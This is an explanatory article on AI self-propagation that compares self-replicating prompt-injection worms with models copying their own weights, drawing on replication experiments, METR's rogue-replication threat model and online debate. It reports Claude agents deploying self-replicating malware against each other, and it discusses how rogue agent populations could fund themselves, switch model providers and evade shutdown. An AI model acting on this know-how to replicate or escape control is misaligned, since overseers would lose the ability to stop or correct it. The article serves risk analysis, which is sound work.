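# Self-replicating prompts and weight exfiltration as two routes to AI self-propagation

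## What is copied in each route, and what each copy needs to run

AI self-propagation is the spread of an AI system, or of instructions that AI systems act on, from one computer or account to the next without a person carrying out each step. It could happen in two main ways. A piece of text can induce an AI assistant to send the same text to other assistants, or a model can copy the files that make it up to another machine and run there. Researchers have demonstrated both in laboratories and call both "AI worms". The shared name is unfortunate because the text is about the size of an email, while the model's files can fill a hard disk.

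### Models, agents and worms

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it a fragment at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are long lists of numbers that store everything it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. On disk they are ordinary files, usually gigabytes to terabytes in size. To run the model, a computer has to load the weights into memory, normally that of specialised chips (graphics processors, or GPUs), and carry out the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. This step is called inference.

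Most users never have a copy of the weights. They send text to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose servers run the model and return the answer. Programmers do the same through a software interface called an API. Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own hardware, and the developer can't refuse them service or withdraw the model later.

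An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. The software that connects them, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, stores notes between sessions and starts the next round. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group at Northeastern University, describes a popular open-source harness in which almost everything particular to an agent is plain text. Separate files hold the agent's character, long-term memory and rules of conduct, and a folder holds daily logs. OpenClaw inserts the rules and some notes on tools into the model's input at every turn, and the rules direct the model to read the character and memory files first. The harness also prompts the agent about every half hour, even if no one has written to it. Two OpenClaw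 agents running on the same model therefore differ mainly in a small folder of text, which they can edit.

An agent's input combines the owner's request, the harness's standing instructions, and the contents of any emails and web pages the agent has opened. All of it reaches the model as text, so the model can mistake text from an outside source for instructions. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares it to phishing. A third party plants instructions in material the model will read, hoping to make it do something the user never asked for. OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but it still describes injection as an industry-wide challenge. A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that also makes the model reproduce it where another model may read it, for example in an outgoing email.

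*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines a computer worm as malware that spreads on a network by replicating itself from one machine to another. A worm has to find a machine it can reach, get into it, and start a copy of itself there. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, relied on flaws that its makers had chosen in advance, so patching those flaws was enough to interrupt it.

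Two terms from the study of worms and epidemics apply to both routes. A hop is one step of spread from one system to the next. The reproduction number is the average number of new systems each affected system goes on to affect, and spread dies out when it is below one.

### The two routes

What separates the routes is what travels, what the copy borrows from its new surroundings, and who sets the process off.

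In the text route, only text is copied. The receiving system supplies the model that reads it, the computer that runs the model, and the account and permissions needed to send the text on. Morris II, a laboratory worm that targeted AI email assistants, worked this way. Guan and colleagues point out that the language model in such attacks is mainly the worm's target or environment, rather than what carries out the attack. An outside attacker normally writes the first message and needs no access to any model's files to do so. Users can unknowingly help the attack. OpenAI warns that a very broad request, such as telling an agent to go through one's email and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. A model could also write the first message, and the text would then spread in the same way.

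In the weight route, a model's weights are copied to another machine and run there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, counts prompts, weights and harness as the parts of a copy. The agents in the study also had to install software to serve the model on the new machine. The text in this route therefore arrives with a model to process it, and once the transfer is complete the copy depends on no outside service. It still needs the host machine's hardware, including enough disk space for the files and a processor with enough memory to run them.

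For the weight route, Air and colleagues distinguish between humans deliberately launching a self-replicating agent and an agent starting to replicate on its own initiative. All their runs began with a prompt that asked for replication, so they measured capability, which is whether a system can do something when it tries, and not propensity, which is how often it does so without being told to. The same distinction applies to text, because an assistant that forwards a hostile message on the message's instructions gives no evidence of what it does unprompted.

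If a person steals a model's weights and runs them on one private server, the theft alone is not propagation. It counts as the weight route only if the copy, or someone using it, makes more copies.

### Size and transfer time

*Personality Self-Replicators*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026), compares the size of an agent's files with the size of a model's weights. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and an agent that also keeps its history and to-do lists might have 1 megabyte. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, take up 1 terabyte, a million times as much as the larger set of agent files.

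Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the upload speed. A slow home connection uploads 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second. At that speed, one megabyte (8 million bits) takes 0.8 seconds, and one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

However, the nine-day figure depends heavily on the connection and the model. The table below adds a connection a hundred times faster and two smaller models. One is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes according to Air and colleagues. The other has 9 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

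| What moves | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent files | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |
| Agent files with history | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| 9-billion-parameter model | 18 GB | 4 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
| 500-billion-parameter model | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |

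The size of the weights slows copying between well-connected servers but does little to prevent it; each replication in the Palisade study took 30 to 60 minutes. Size matters more where an owner monitors or limits outgoing traffic, since a terabyte is much easier to notice than a megabyte.

The hardware requirement also depends on the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two data-centre GPUs in the Palisade study, and few servers on the public internet have comparable hardware. But Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected hardware, the class of device that includes Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine hardware types they tested. They expect a replicator on such devices to be slow, taking days to double, but their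 results still weaken the assumption that the weight route needs a data centre at every hop.

### The price of being small

A self-replicating prompt is small because it doesn't include the model, so it needs a model that will act on it in every system it reaches.

Whether a self-replicating prompt keeps spreading can depend on a small difference in how often assistants follow its instruction. Suppose each affected assistant passes the message to ten others, and 8 percent of those follow the instruction. The reproduction number is then 10 × 0.08 = 0.8. A hundred initial cases produce 80 more, then 64, then 51, until the spread stops at a total of about 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 assistants, including the first 100. If 12 percent follow the instruction, the reproduction number is 1.2, and the message keeps spreading until it runs short of new assistants. The company that runs the model can change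 this rate for all its users at once by retraining the model or filtering its input.

The weight route has a different weak factor. Its reproduction number depends on how many machines a copy can reach, how often it gets into them, and how many of those have the hardware to run it. No provider controls the copy's access to its model. Guan and colleagues note that their own worm runs on an open-weight model, so the refusals and rate limits of commercial AI platforms don't affect it.

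A copied model can still refuse, because it keeps whatever safety training it had, at least until someone removes it. In the Palisade study, the copied Qwen model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third hop. But these refusals depend on copied files that the original developer can no longer update.

### Cases that fit neither pure type

Agent-file replication is the most important of these. An agent copies the small text files that define it to a new server and starts a second instance there. Both instances call a model that someone else runs, so no weights are moved. In a harmless example from eggsyntax, a user named Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud service. The agent rents a server with Alice's credentials, downloads the public OpenClaw software, copies its own files across and starts the new instance, which has the same character and memory as the original.

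An agent that copies its own files looks like the text route, since only text is copied and the model belongs to somebody else, but the copy gets its model differently. A self-replicating prompt takes over an assistant that another person has already set up and is paying for, whereas the agent creates a new assistant, which needs a server, an account with a model provider and, eventually, money. In the post, eggsyntax notes that free hosting exists, but one commenter objected that the frontier models an effective agent needs are expensive to run, which leaves little room for a self-funding population of such agents. The agent can, however, switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one.

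An agent that has been copying only its files is using the weight route if it switches to an open-weight model on a machine it controls and copies that model too. eggsyntax expects the two routes to merge this way as open models improve, but considers agent-file replication the milder threat and likely to come sooner. The post's term for agent-file replication is "personality self-replication", but a commenter objected that "personality" is too close to "persona", which means something else. "Agent-file replication" avoids that confusion. eggsyntax credits RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, with describing the same case earlier under the label "API only".

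Guan and colleagues built a hybrid of the two routes. On a compromised machine with a suitable GPU, their worm installs an open-weight model. On a weaker machine it installs only the agent software, which sends requests to a copy that has a model. In their test network 28 of the 33 machines had no GPU, so most copies could only use a model running elsewhere. They depend on other parts of the same worm for this, rather than on a company that could cut off their access. In the main runs, a shared pool of GPUs ran the models for all the agents, and the researchers tested the installation of new model servers separately. Their figures for spread across the network therefore count copies of the agent rather than copies of the model.

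A persona is a recognisable character that a model takes on, usually in response to a particular prompt. In 2025 some users of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, came to believe that they had "awakened" such a character, and posted the prompts so that others could call it up too. People persuaded by the text pasted it into new conversations themselves, so no assistant had to send anything. The prompts are short, but they depend on the model to produce the character. OpenAI trained its models against these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually removed GPT-4o from its chat product. The prompts are still available, but on other models they generally fail to bring back the same character.

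An experiment in April 2026 tested whether fine-tuning, which alters a model's weights by training it a little further on new examples, could get around that dependence. The researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations until the model readily adopted it. They then gave this model the persona's prompt and had it discuss with a helper model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should preserve. The helper turned the discussion into a specification, and the two models generated 50 new conversations to fit it. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on those 50 alone, then did the same with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model of a different design.

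To test whether the persona had carried over, they asked each model, without the persona's prompt, to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2. They then subtracted the average of the other six ratings from the persona's rating. The result was −1.08 for ordinary GPT-4o and +1.38 for GPT-4o trained on the 50 conversations. Llama's score rose only slightly, from +0.25 to +0.42. In another test, the original model saw pairs of answers and had to pick its own. When the trained GPT-4o also had the persona's prompt, the original model picked correctly 29 times out of 50, which is consistent with guessing.

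That last result is weaker than it looks, because fifty trials are too few to reliably distinguish guessing from a true success rate of 60 percent. More importantly, when the new model answered without the prompt, the original told its own answers from the new model's 49 times out of 50. When ordinary GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, answered under the prompt, the original mistook that model's answers for its own 39 times out of 50. The recognisable behaviour therefore came largely from the prompt, while fine-tuning changed what the model said it preferred to be. The experiment shows that a short set of example conversations can shift another model towards a persona, and that a model can help to write them. It doesn't show that a persona can move intact without its prompt. The researchers also started and ran every stage, so the experiment gives little evidence of how likely a model is to do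 this on its own.

In this case, the copied text changes the weights of the model that receives it, rather than appearing in that model's input. It needs another model's weights and permission to train them.

The last case is ordinary malware written by an AI. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports a test in which Anthropic gave three instances of one Claude model competing objectives on the same codebase, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against each other. The test is part of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of what happens when agents share codebases, markets and other social systems. The result is relevant to what agents are inclined to do, but self-replicating code needs no language model once it exists. If the code carries neither weights nor text for a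 model to act on, the AI that wrote it has not spread, and defenders face a conventional worm.

| Type | What it carries | What it borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating prompt | A short text | Someone's running assistant, with its model and permissions |
| Weight copying | Weights, harness and prompt | Hardware able to run the model |
| Hybrid worm of Guan and colleagues | Agent software, plus weights on GPU machines | Hardware; on weak machines, also the model on another copy |
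| Agent-file replication | Text files, about 50 KB to 1 MB | A server and access to a provider's model |
| Persona passed on by hand | A prompt | A person to paste it and a model that adopts it |
| Persona moved by fine-tuning | Example conversations | Another model's weights and the means to train them |
| Malware written by an AI | Program code | A vulnerable computer, but no model |

### Guarded weights and open weights

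Weight exfiltration means moving a model's weights out of the place where their owner guards them, whether a person or the model does it. Writers often use the phrase more loosely, for any copying of weights. Most experiments on the weight route involve no exfiltration in the strict sense, because they use open-weight models, whose weights aren't guarded.

A Claude or GPT model that works through an API can't copy its own weights, because they sit on its developer's servers and it has no access to them. When Air and colleagues tested these models in the Palisade study, they placed Qwen weights on the starting machine and had the agents copy those instead. In some runs, the agent worked out that the same Qwen model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it to the target from there, though nobody had suggested it.

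Zhou and Freeman likewise allow for a worm that either carries its weights with it or downloads them again from a public model hub. Downloading them removes much of the disadvantage of size, because only the agent software and a prompt have to pass from one compromised machine to the next.

This shortcut isn't available when the weights are guarded. eggsyntax considers exfiltration difficult for current models, partly because the files are so large and partly because some laboratories have begun to add safeguards against it. Air and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model acting on its own initiative would have to get its weights out or recreate them. It would then need hardware that can run them, which may be far more than a Qwen model needs. An experiment with open weights tests the later steps (getting into a machine, installing the model and starting the copy) but not the theft of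 the weights.

When an agent built on Claude installs Qwen on a new machine with the same harness and prompt, whether it has replicated depends on what counts as the "self". If the self is a set of weights, the agent has not copied itself, because the new machine runs a different model. If the self is the agent, with its instructions and tools, then it has made a copy of a sort, though the substitute model's abilities and refusals may be quite unlike those of the original.

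## Threat analyses: which route comes first and which does more harm

Forecasts of which route will arrive first, and which will do more harm, still rest mainly on argument. Several start from an analysis of weight exfiltration by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do.

### METR's rogue replication model

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR defined a capability called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system has it to the extent that it can do four things without help: make money, by freelancing or crime; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and harness on new systems and improve itself; and detect when a strategy is failing and try another.

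METR deliberately left weight exfiltration off the list because it wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. In that case the model wouldn't need to break out of anything, and whoever held the weights could fine-tune it to replicate better.

METR's 2024 threat model, rogue replication, describes what a self-replicating AI system could do outside human control. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, draws on it to describe a system that acquires computing power, copies its weights to new servers and adapts when people try to shut it down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, uses the same term for agents that become a self-sustaining population and outlast their original task.

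A population like that has to obtain resources faster than it uses them up. Suppose a copy costs $200 to set up and $50 a day to run, and earns $60 a day. Each copy's $10 daily surplus pays for another copy after 20 days, so the population doubles in that time. If competition cuts earnings to $45 a day, every copy runs at a loss, and the population dies out when its savings are gone, however good the copies are at installing themselves.

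Competition also limits scale. In 2023, METR worried about a system that could produce large numbers of copies outside human control, but copies that sell the same services or run the same scams take income from one another. The maximum size of a rogue population therefore depends on how much money it can obtain, which is harder to estimate than whether a model can install itself.

The assumption that shutdown would be hard is easier to accept. Copies of weights are exact, so one surviving copy is enough to start again. According to *The Closing Window*, authorities would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied a model's weights further, even if only a limited group had received them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across many organisations' systems. A company might believe it had decommissioned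 its agents while some kept running, and outsiders could still trace their actions back to the company.

It's less clear how capable a system would have to be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR for a threshold of tasks that take weeks, and says GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. Air and colleagues cite a later METR estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, GPT-5 was about 5.1 doublings short in August 2025. At that rate, closing the gap would take roughly 20 months, most of which have now passed. However, METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks, and a model that does well on them may still be poor at earning enough to keep running while people try to stop it.

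A worm on hijacked machines wouldn't need to earn money to pay for computing, so it could replicate without meeting METR's first two conditions, and the weeks-long threshold may be too high for it. It also doesn't have to be motivated to escape, since a person can launch it. Air and colleagues note that both criminals and state-aligned groups have reasons to do so, such as evading sanctions or keeping access to a network while its defenders respond. A model escaping on its own initiative is a more distant prospect. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own confinement by October 2026, but it counts full escape as still hypothetical.

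### The argument that agent files come first

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) argues that replication by copying an agent's files should appear sooner, and at a lower level of capability, than replication by stealing and hosting weights, because it takes much less skill. An agent's files are small, and current models can easily upload them to a server and install the public software that runs them.

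The copies would still rely on companies that rent out servers, sell access to models and process payments, and any of these could cut them off. eggsyntax therefore expects them to do roughly the kind of harm computer viruses do: cryptocurrency scams, phishing, spam, and the use of other people's computing power. Weight replication would come later and be worse. It needs a more advanced model, and eggsyntax thinks a model advanced enough to manage it would also make an AI takeover a real risk.

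This argument doesn't include a ranking for self-replicating prompts, but by the same reasoning they would come earlier still, because such a prompt uses an assistant that is already running. Researchers had also demonstrated one in the laboratory before eggsyntax wrote the post, so the dispute is about what comes second.

### Does agent-file replication arrive sooner?

Copying the files may be trivial, but the new agent also has to stay running. Some owners have given their agents a credit card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account, which would cover the first bills. After that the agent needs an income. eggsyntax lists experiments with prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrency tokens and job applications, and says that many fail and some succeed. The successes are hard to tell from hype, partly because some of the agents' owners or others are selling a guide to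 making money with OpenClaw. Agent-file replication therefore has the same financial problem as METR's rogue population, and the agent also has to pay for a commercial model.

Several people who replied to the post doubted that current agents could get even that far. One said that websites are already good at detecting bots, and that almost every agent they had used failed a common CAPTCHA. An agent that can write the commands to set up a server may therefore fail to open the account. The same commenter expected replicators to fail many times before succeeding, which would let defenders study the failed attempts.

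Another commenter, who was running an OpenClaw agent for research, found it too passive to be a threat because it kept asking permission, often even for things its owner wanted done. The commenter argued that even someone who deliberately set up an agent to spread and do harm would fail, because the frontier model behind it would tend to refuse. A third had never seen a model buy itself a domain name unprompted.

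eggsyntax replied to a similar question that it mostly doesn't matter how a line of agents gets out of human control. A person might intend it, or might write a prompt that has that effect by accident. At least one developer has publicly promoted a project to create self-replicating agents, so some people will clearly try. This is a good answer to the claim that agents have no motive of their own. It's a weaker answer to the claim that the model would refuse, because a person who wants a replicator still needs a model that will go along with it.

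The commenter with the passive agent expected that obstacle to disappear within six to nine months, when open-weight models became as capable as the frontier models of March 2026. People can remove the safety training from an open-weight model. But if agent-file replication depends on such a model, it loses most of its head start over weight copying, because an agent running a capable open-weight model can copy the weights as well as the files, given a suitable machine.

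The forecasts in the discussion differed partly because they covered different events. One commenter gave even odds that this kind of replicator would appear by the end of 2026. eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from it that year below 20 percent, excluding scams that people start themselves. Both forecasts could be right, because the first replicators might not be capable enough to do much damage.

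### Would dependence on providers make it easier to stop?

In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated models could run an agent over long periods, and that open-weight models were still bad at it. A replicator would therefore depend on models sold by a handful of companies, and would stop if all of them refused to serve it.

Model providers and hosting companies would have to recognise a self-replicating agent before they could act against it. Model providers process tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text) a day, as eggsyntax pointed out to a commenter who expected replicators to leave an obvious trail, and a successful agent would blend into that traffic. To a hosting company, it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Legitimate software also routinely rents servers, creates accounts and copies files.

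A replicator that one provider blocks can switch to another, or to an open-weight model. One commenter concluded that nobody could then shut it down by refusing to run its model, and that a sufficiently varied population would be very hard to stop by any coordinated action. eggsyntax agreed that shutdown gets much harder at that point, and rated its difficulty anywhere from simple to very difficult. The hardest case is an agent with an open-weight model on a decentralised hosting network. The post's example of such a network is Moltbunker, but eggsyntax suspected the project was a cryptocurrency scam, and a commenter found that it had no working demonstration. Moltbunker therefore illustrates what someone might build, but is little evidence that such a network exists.

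An agent's financial records could help defenders, because public ledgers make most cryptocurrency payments traceable. One commenter thought an agent would find it extremely hard to launder its money well enough to hide. But tracing a payment doesn't stop it, and eggsyntax suspected that agents could move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut the old ones down.

Incomplete suppression might make matters worse, which a commenter compared to a course of antibiotics that kills most of the bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. The commenter also expected replicators to produce many poorly funded copies rather than a few well-funded ones. Suppose an agent has one ether (a unit of cryptocurrency), enough to buy about 500 million tokens from a model provider. If it gives everything to one copy and a scammer empties that copy's wallet, replication ends. If it divides the money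 among 100 copies, each can buy only about 5 million tokens before it must support itself, but a theft from one leaves 99 still funded. Closing accounts one at a time would do little to stop that many copies.

The history of ordinary malware also suggests that even a well-organised shutdown may not last. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the widespread malware Emotet, but eggsyntax notes that it was spreading again within a year.

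Dependence on providers makes agent-file replication easier to stop as long as few companies have a suitable model. Self-replicating prompts are more exposed to what providers do, because an agent can switch providers but a prompt has to work on whatever model reads it.

### Is weight replication rarer but worse?

eggsyntax contrasts agents that copy text files with models that exfiltrate their own weights. For a frontier model whose developer guards its weights, the contrast is reasonable, because a model that could get them out and run them elsewhere would probably be dangerous in other ways too.

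A model with open weights doesn't have to get past anyone's security, so it could be much weaker. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in a simplified test. Based on how quickly small models have improved, Zhou and Freeman expected them to reach the same level by the end of 2026.

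Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The first two objections bear on whether a model would do this unprompted, which the experiment didn't measure. The third is more serious, because the test left out breaking in. Even so, GLM-5.2, which nobody would call capable of taking over the world, could find other machines, copy itself to them and start a working model there.

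That undermines the last step of eggsyntax's argument. The ability to copy weights isn't a reliable sign that a model is dangerous in other respects. *The Closing Window* notes that some systems with the full ARA capability might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

The step holds in a weaker form. A weight replicator is harder to stop than an agent-file replicator of the same ability, because no company can withdraw its model. Nolan points out that frontier models, some thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Nobody has that control over a small model that anyone can download. For now, the models that are hardest to track are among the least capable, and the damage they do will depend on how long that lasts. In *The Closing Window*'s worst case, a catastrophically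 dangerous model escapes and is small enough to run on computers that no authority monitors. According to the paper, such a model would very likely be small enough, given the size of current frontier models.

One commenter thought that eggsyntax had also underrated agent files. A large population of agents under evolutionary pressure might become dangerous even if no single agent could improve itself much, and this would happen outside the labs where developers try to make models safe. Whether it could happen depends on how well such agents evolve.

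### Mutation and selection

Evolution needs copies that differ in ways that affect how many further copies each one makes. Agent files easily come to differ, because an agent changes its own files whenever it adds to its memory or edits its rules. eggsyntax expects the agents that spread best to become more common, so that over time the population gets better at surviving and more inclined to spread, within the limits of the underlying model.

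A commenter pointed out that these mutations do not have to be random. An agent could predict a threat, work out what change would help and write it into its successor. It could also merge its files with another agent's, or make a much larger change in one step than is normally possible through an animal's genes.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and says that copies which evade detection or make money more efficiently will naturally replace the others. That is true only if the population lasts long enough and better variants arise. eggsyntax was more cautious in the discussion, writing that many evolutionary lines go extinct and that much depends on how the average changed copy compares with its parent.

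If each agent makes an average of 1.2 copies, but a quarter of the copies contain an edit that stops them working, the reproduction number is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 and the population shrinks. A hundred agents would still produce about 900 more working copies before dying out, and if one copy in 500 had a useful improvement, one would probably turn up in that time. Changing the files less often would do less damage, but it would also leave less variation for selection to act on.

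eggsyntax thinks evolution will affect agent files sooner than weights, which are much harder to alter usefully. But a model that copies its weights can also pass on text. In Anthropic's experiments, according to Nolan, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at setting up the model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. The copies inherited advice, and nothing in this result required the less successful ones to die out. But it does mean that the weight route can have a form of inheritance without any change to the weights.

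Selection might not favour harmful agents. One commenter argued that theft and fraud are a small part of the economy compared with honest trade, so most self-replicating agents might be ones that people were happy to do business with. In a separate exchange about agents designed to defend against replicators, eggsyntax suggested that agents that put effort into being useful would tend to lose to agents that only survive and copy themselves. Both arguments depend on how replicators get their resources. Usefulness helps an agent spread if customers pay for those resources, but if the agent runs on stolen accounts, being useful only takes effort away from surviving and copying.

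### Early failures as warnings

Incompetent early replicators might do some good. eggsyntax suggests that dealing with them could give defenders practice for worse threats. A commenter added that clumsy agents might steal the cryptocurrency that is easiest to take, leaving less for a more capable successor. The commenter also worried that if no replicators appeared for a long time, defenders would have no experience when an effective one arrived.

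Another commenter hoped that visible rogue agents would alarm the public, and suggested that it might be better not to have good defences against them. eggsyntax objected that an incident has no value as a warning if people chose not to prevent it, and the commenter largely conceded the point.

A failure can also reassure people. One reply predicted that early replicators would make mistakes no human would make, and that people who didn't want to believe in the risk would share the funniest examples. Even a widely seen incident may therefore not work as a warning. If an agent loses its money in an obvious scam, most people who see it may conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

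### Why the two routes may merge

An agent that calls a commercial model can lose access to it at any time. It can avoid this once it is able to run an open-weight model or exfiltrate the weights of the model it already uses, so eggsyntax expects agent-file replication to turn into the weight route as models improve. Having its own model would usually be the better strategy for an agent trying to avoid shutdown.

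The merger needn't be complete, because some machines will be able to run only the lighter kind of agent, as in the hybrid worm that Guan and colleagues built. Self-replicating prompts fit this forecast less well, since a message passed between other people's assistants has no machine of its own on which to install a model. It would first have to make one of those assistants set up a new agent.

The timing of the two threats depends mostly on how good open-weight models are. When eggsyntax wrote, these models were too weak to run a capable agent for long, so it was reasonable to treat agent files as a separate and earlier threat. If small models improve as Zhou and Freeman expect, the period in which an agent can copy its files but not a usable model may be short.

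### GovAI's estimate for AI-written worms

None of these arguments includes an estimate of what the damage would cost. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates the cost of damage from worms that people write with AI help and then release. It excludes worms that can act as agents and change their own code after release. Its estimate applies to neither route, because the worms it covers carry no model weights and no text for a model to act on.

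They address a still narrower subject, worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. They argue that the main obstacle to building one is getting an "elite exploit". This is their term for code that can take over a computer remotely, with at least administrator privileges and no action by the user, and that works on software running on more than 10 million systems.

The best evidence for this comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and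 NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine.

To estimate what AI might add, Halstead and Righetti compared a baseline with no further AI progress to a hypothetical in which frontier AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time effort. By default, they assumed the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. They then combined estimates of how many attackers could launch a worm, how many would be willing to, and how much damage it would do. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, to estimate the overall risk directly.

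In the first calculation, the hypothetical added roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. In the survey, the experts' and forecasters' median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

These estimates assume that AI gives hackers this ability, and there are strong reasons to be cautious about them. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about how capable middle-ranking attackers are and how willing states would be to launch a worm. The historical evidence is also mixed. The 2017 leak made the exploits available to everyone, yet Halstead and Righetti themselves say that states carried out the recent major attacks. Their main evidence that many individuals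 would release worms if they could comes from 1998 to 2005, when individual hackers regularly did so.

The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the hypothetical level in 2031, and its median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model much better at developing exploits than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they thought AI had not yet reached the level, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would reach it.

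Respondents also considered two ways of reducing the risk: keeping the models proprietary and protected by safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before an open-weight release. The median respondent expected both to help, but respondents largely disagreed on how much, and some thought a later release of the weights would undo much of the benefit.

The dollar figures therefore don't show which route would do more harm. The argument about elite exploits is more useful, because the weight route also needs a way into each machine, and an exploit that opened 10 million of them would help it greatly. The need for such an exploit has held back ordinary worms, but a worm that carries a model may not need one, because it can look for a different weakness on each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. A self-replicating prompt needs no software exploit, only an assistant that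 follows it and has permission to send messages.

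## Laboratory experiments with text that copies itself

Self-replicating prompts have worked in the laboratory since 2024. The early experiments used simplified email assistants, while some from 2026 used agent software that tens of thousands of people run. The experiments measure fairly well how often one agent picks up a text from another and passes it on. How far the text would then spread depends on which agents are in contact with each other, and they mostly had to make assumptions about those contacts.

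### How one hop works

An agent reads text from outside, such as an email or a group chat message. Its model treats part of the text as an instruction and follows it, which includes copying the text into something the agent writes, such as a reply or a shared file. Another agent reads that output, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle can break at any of these points. The agent may never open the message, or it may recognise that the instruction doesn't come from its owner. It may carry out a harmful task but leave the text out of its reply, or write the text somewhere no other agent looks.

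In the simplest version, all this happens in one session, and the agent stops spreading the text once it drops out of the model's input. Agents that keep files between sessions make a longer version possible. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes it as three events in a fixed order: the agent writes outside text into a file, the harness later loads that file into the model's input, and the model then takes a risky action, such as messaging other agents. The agent can do any amount of unrelated work between these events. If the harness runs the agent on a schedule, it will load the file without anyone sending a second message.

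Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing. When a language model reads hostile text, the text can corrupt how the model decides what to do next. Security engineers have traditionally associated corruption with writing to a file, and worried that reading one would leak secrets.

Experiments also differ in what copies the text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in some earlier attacks, a shared memory stored incoming messages word for word, so the storage system copied the text without anyone having to persuade the model of anything. Other attacks used strings of characters that make a model repeat them as soon as they enter its input. These spread well but leave the agent unable to do anything else. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, agents adopt an idea and argue for it in their own messages. This copying is the least exact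 of the three, and a paraphrase can easily lose the instruction to pass the idea on.

### Morris II and Prompt Infection

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi first described Morris II in March 2024 and updated their paper in 2025. They named it after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* traces both worms to the same weakness, which is that the computer doesn't separate data from the commands that control it.

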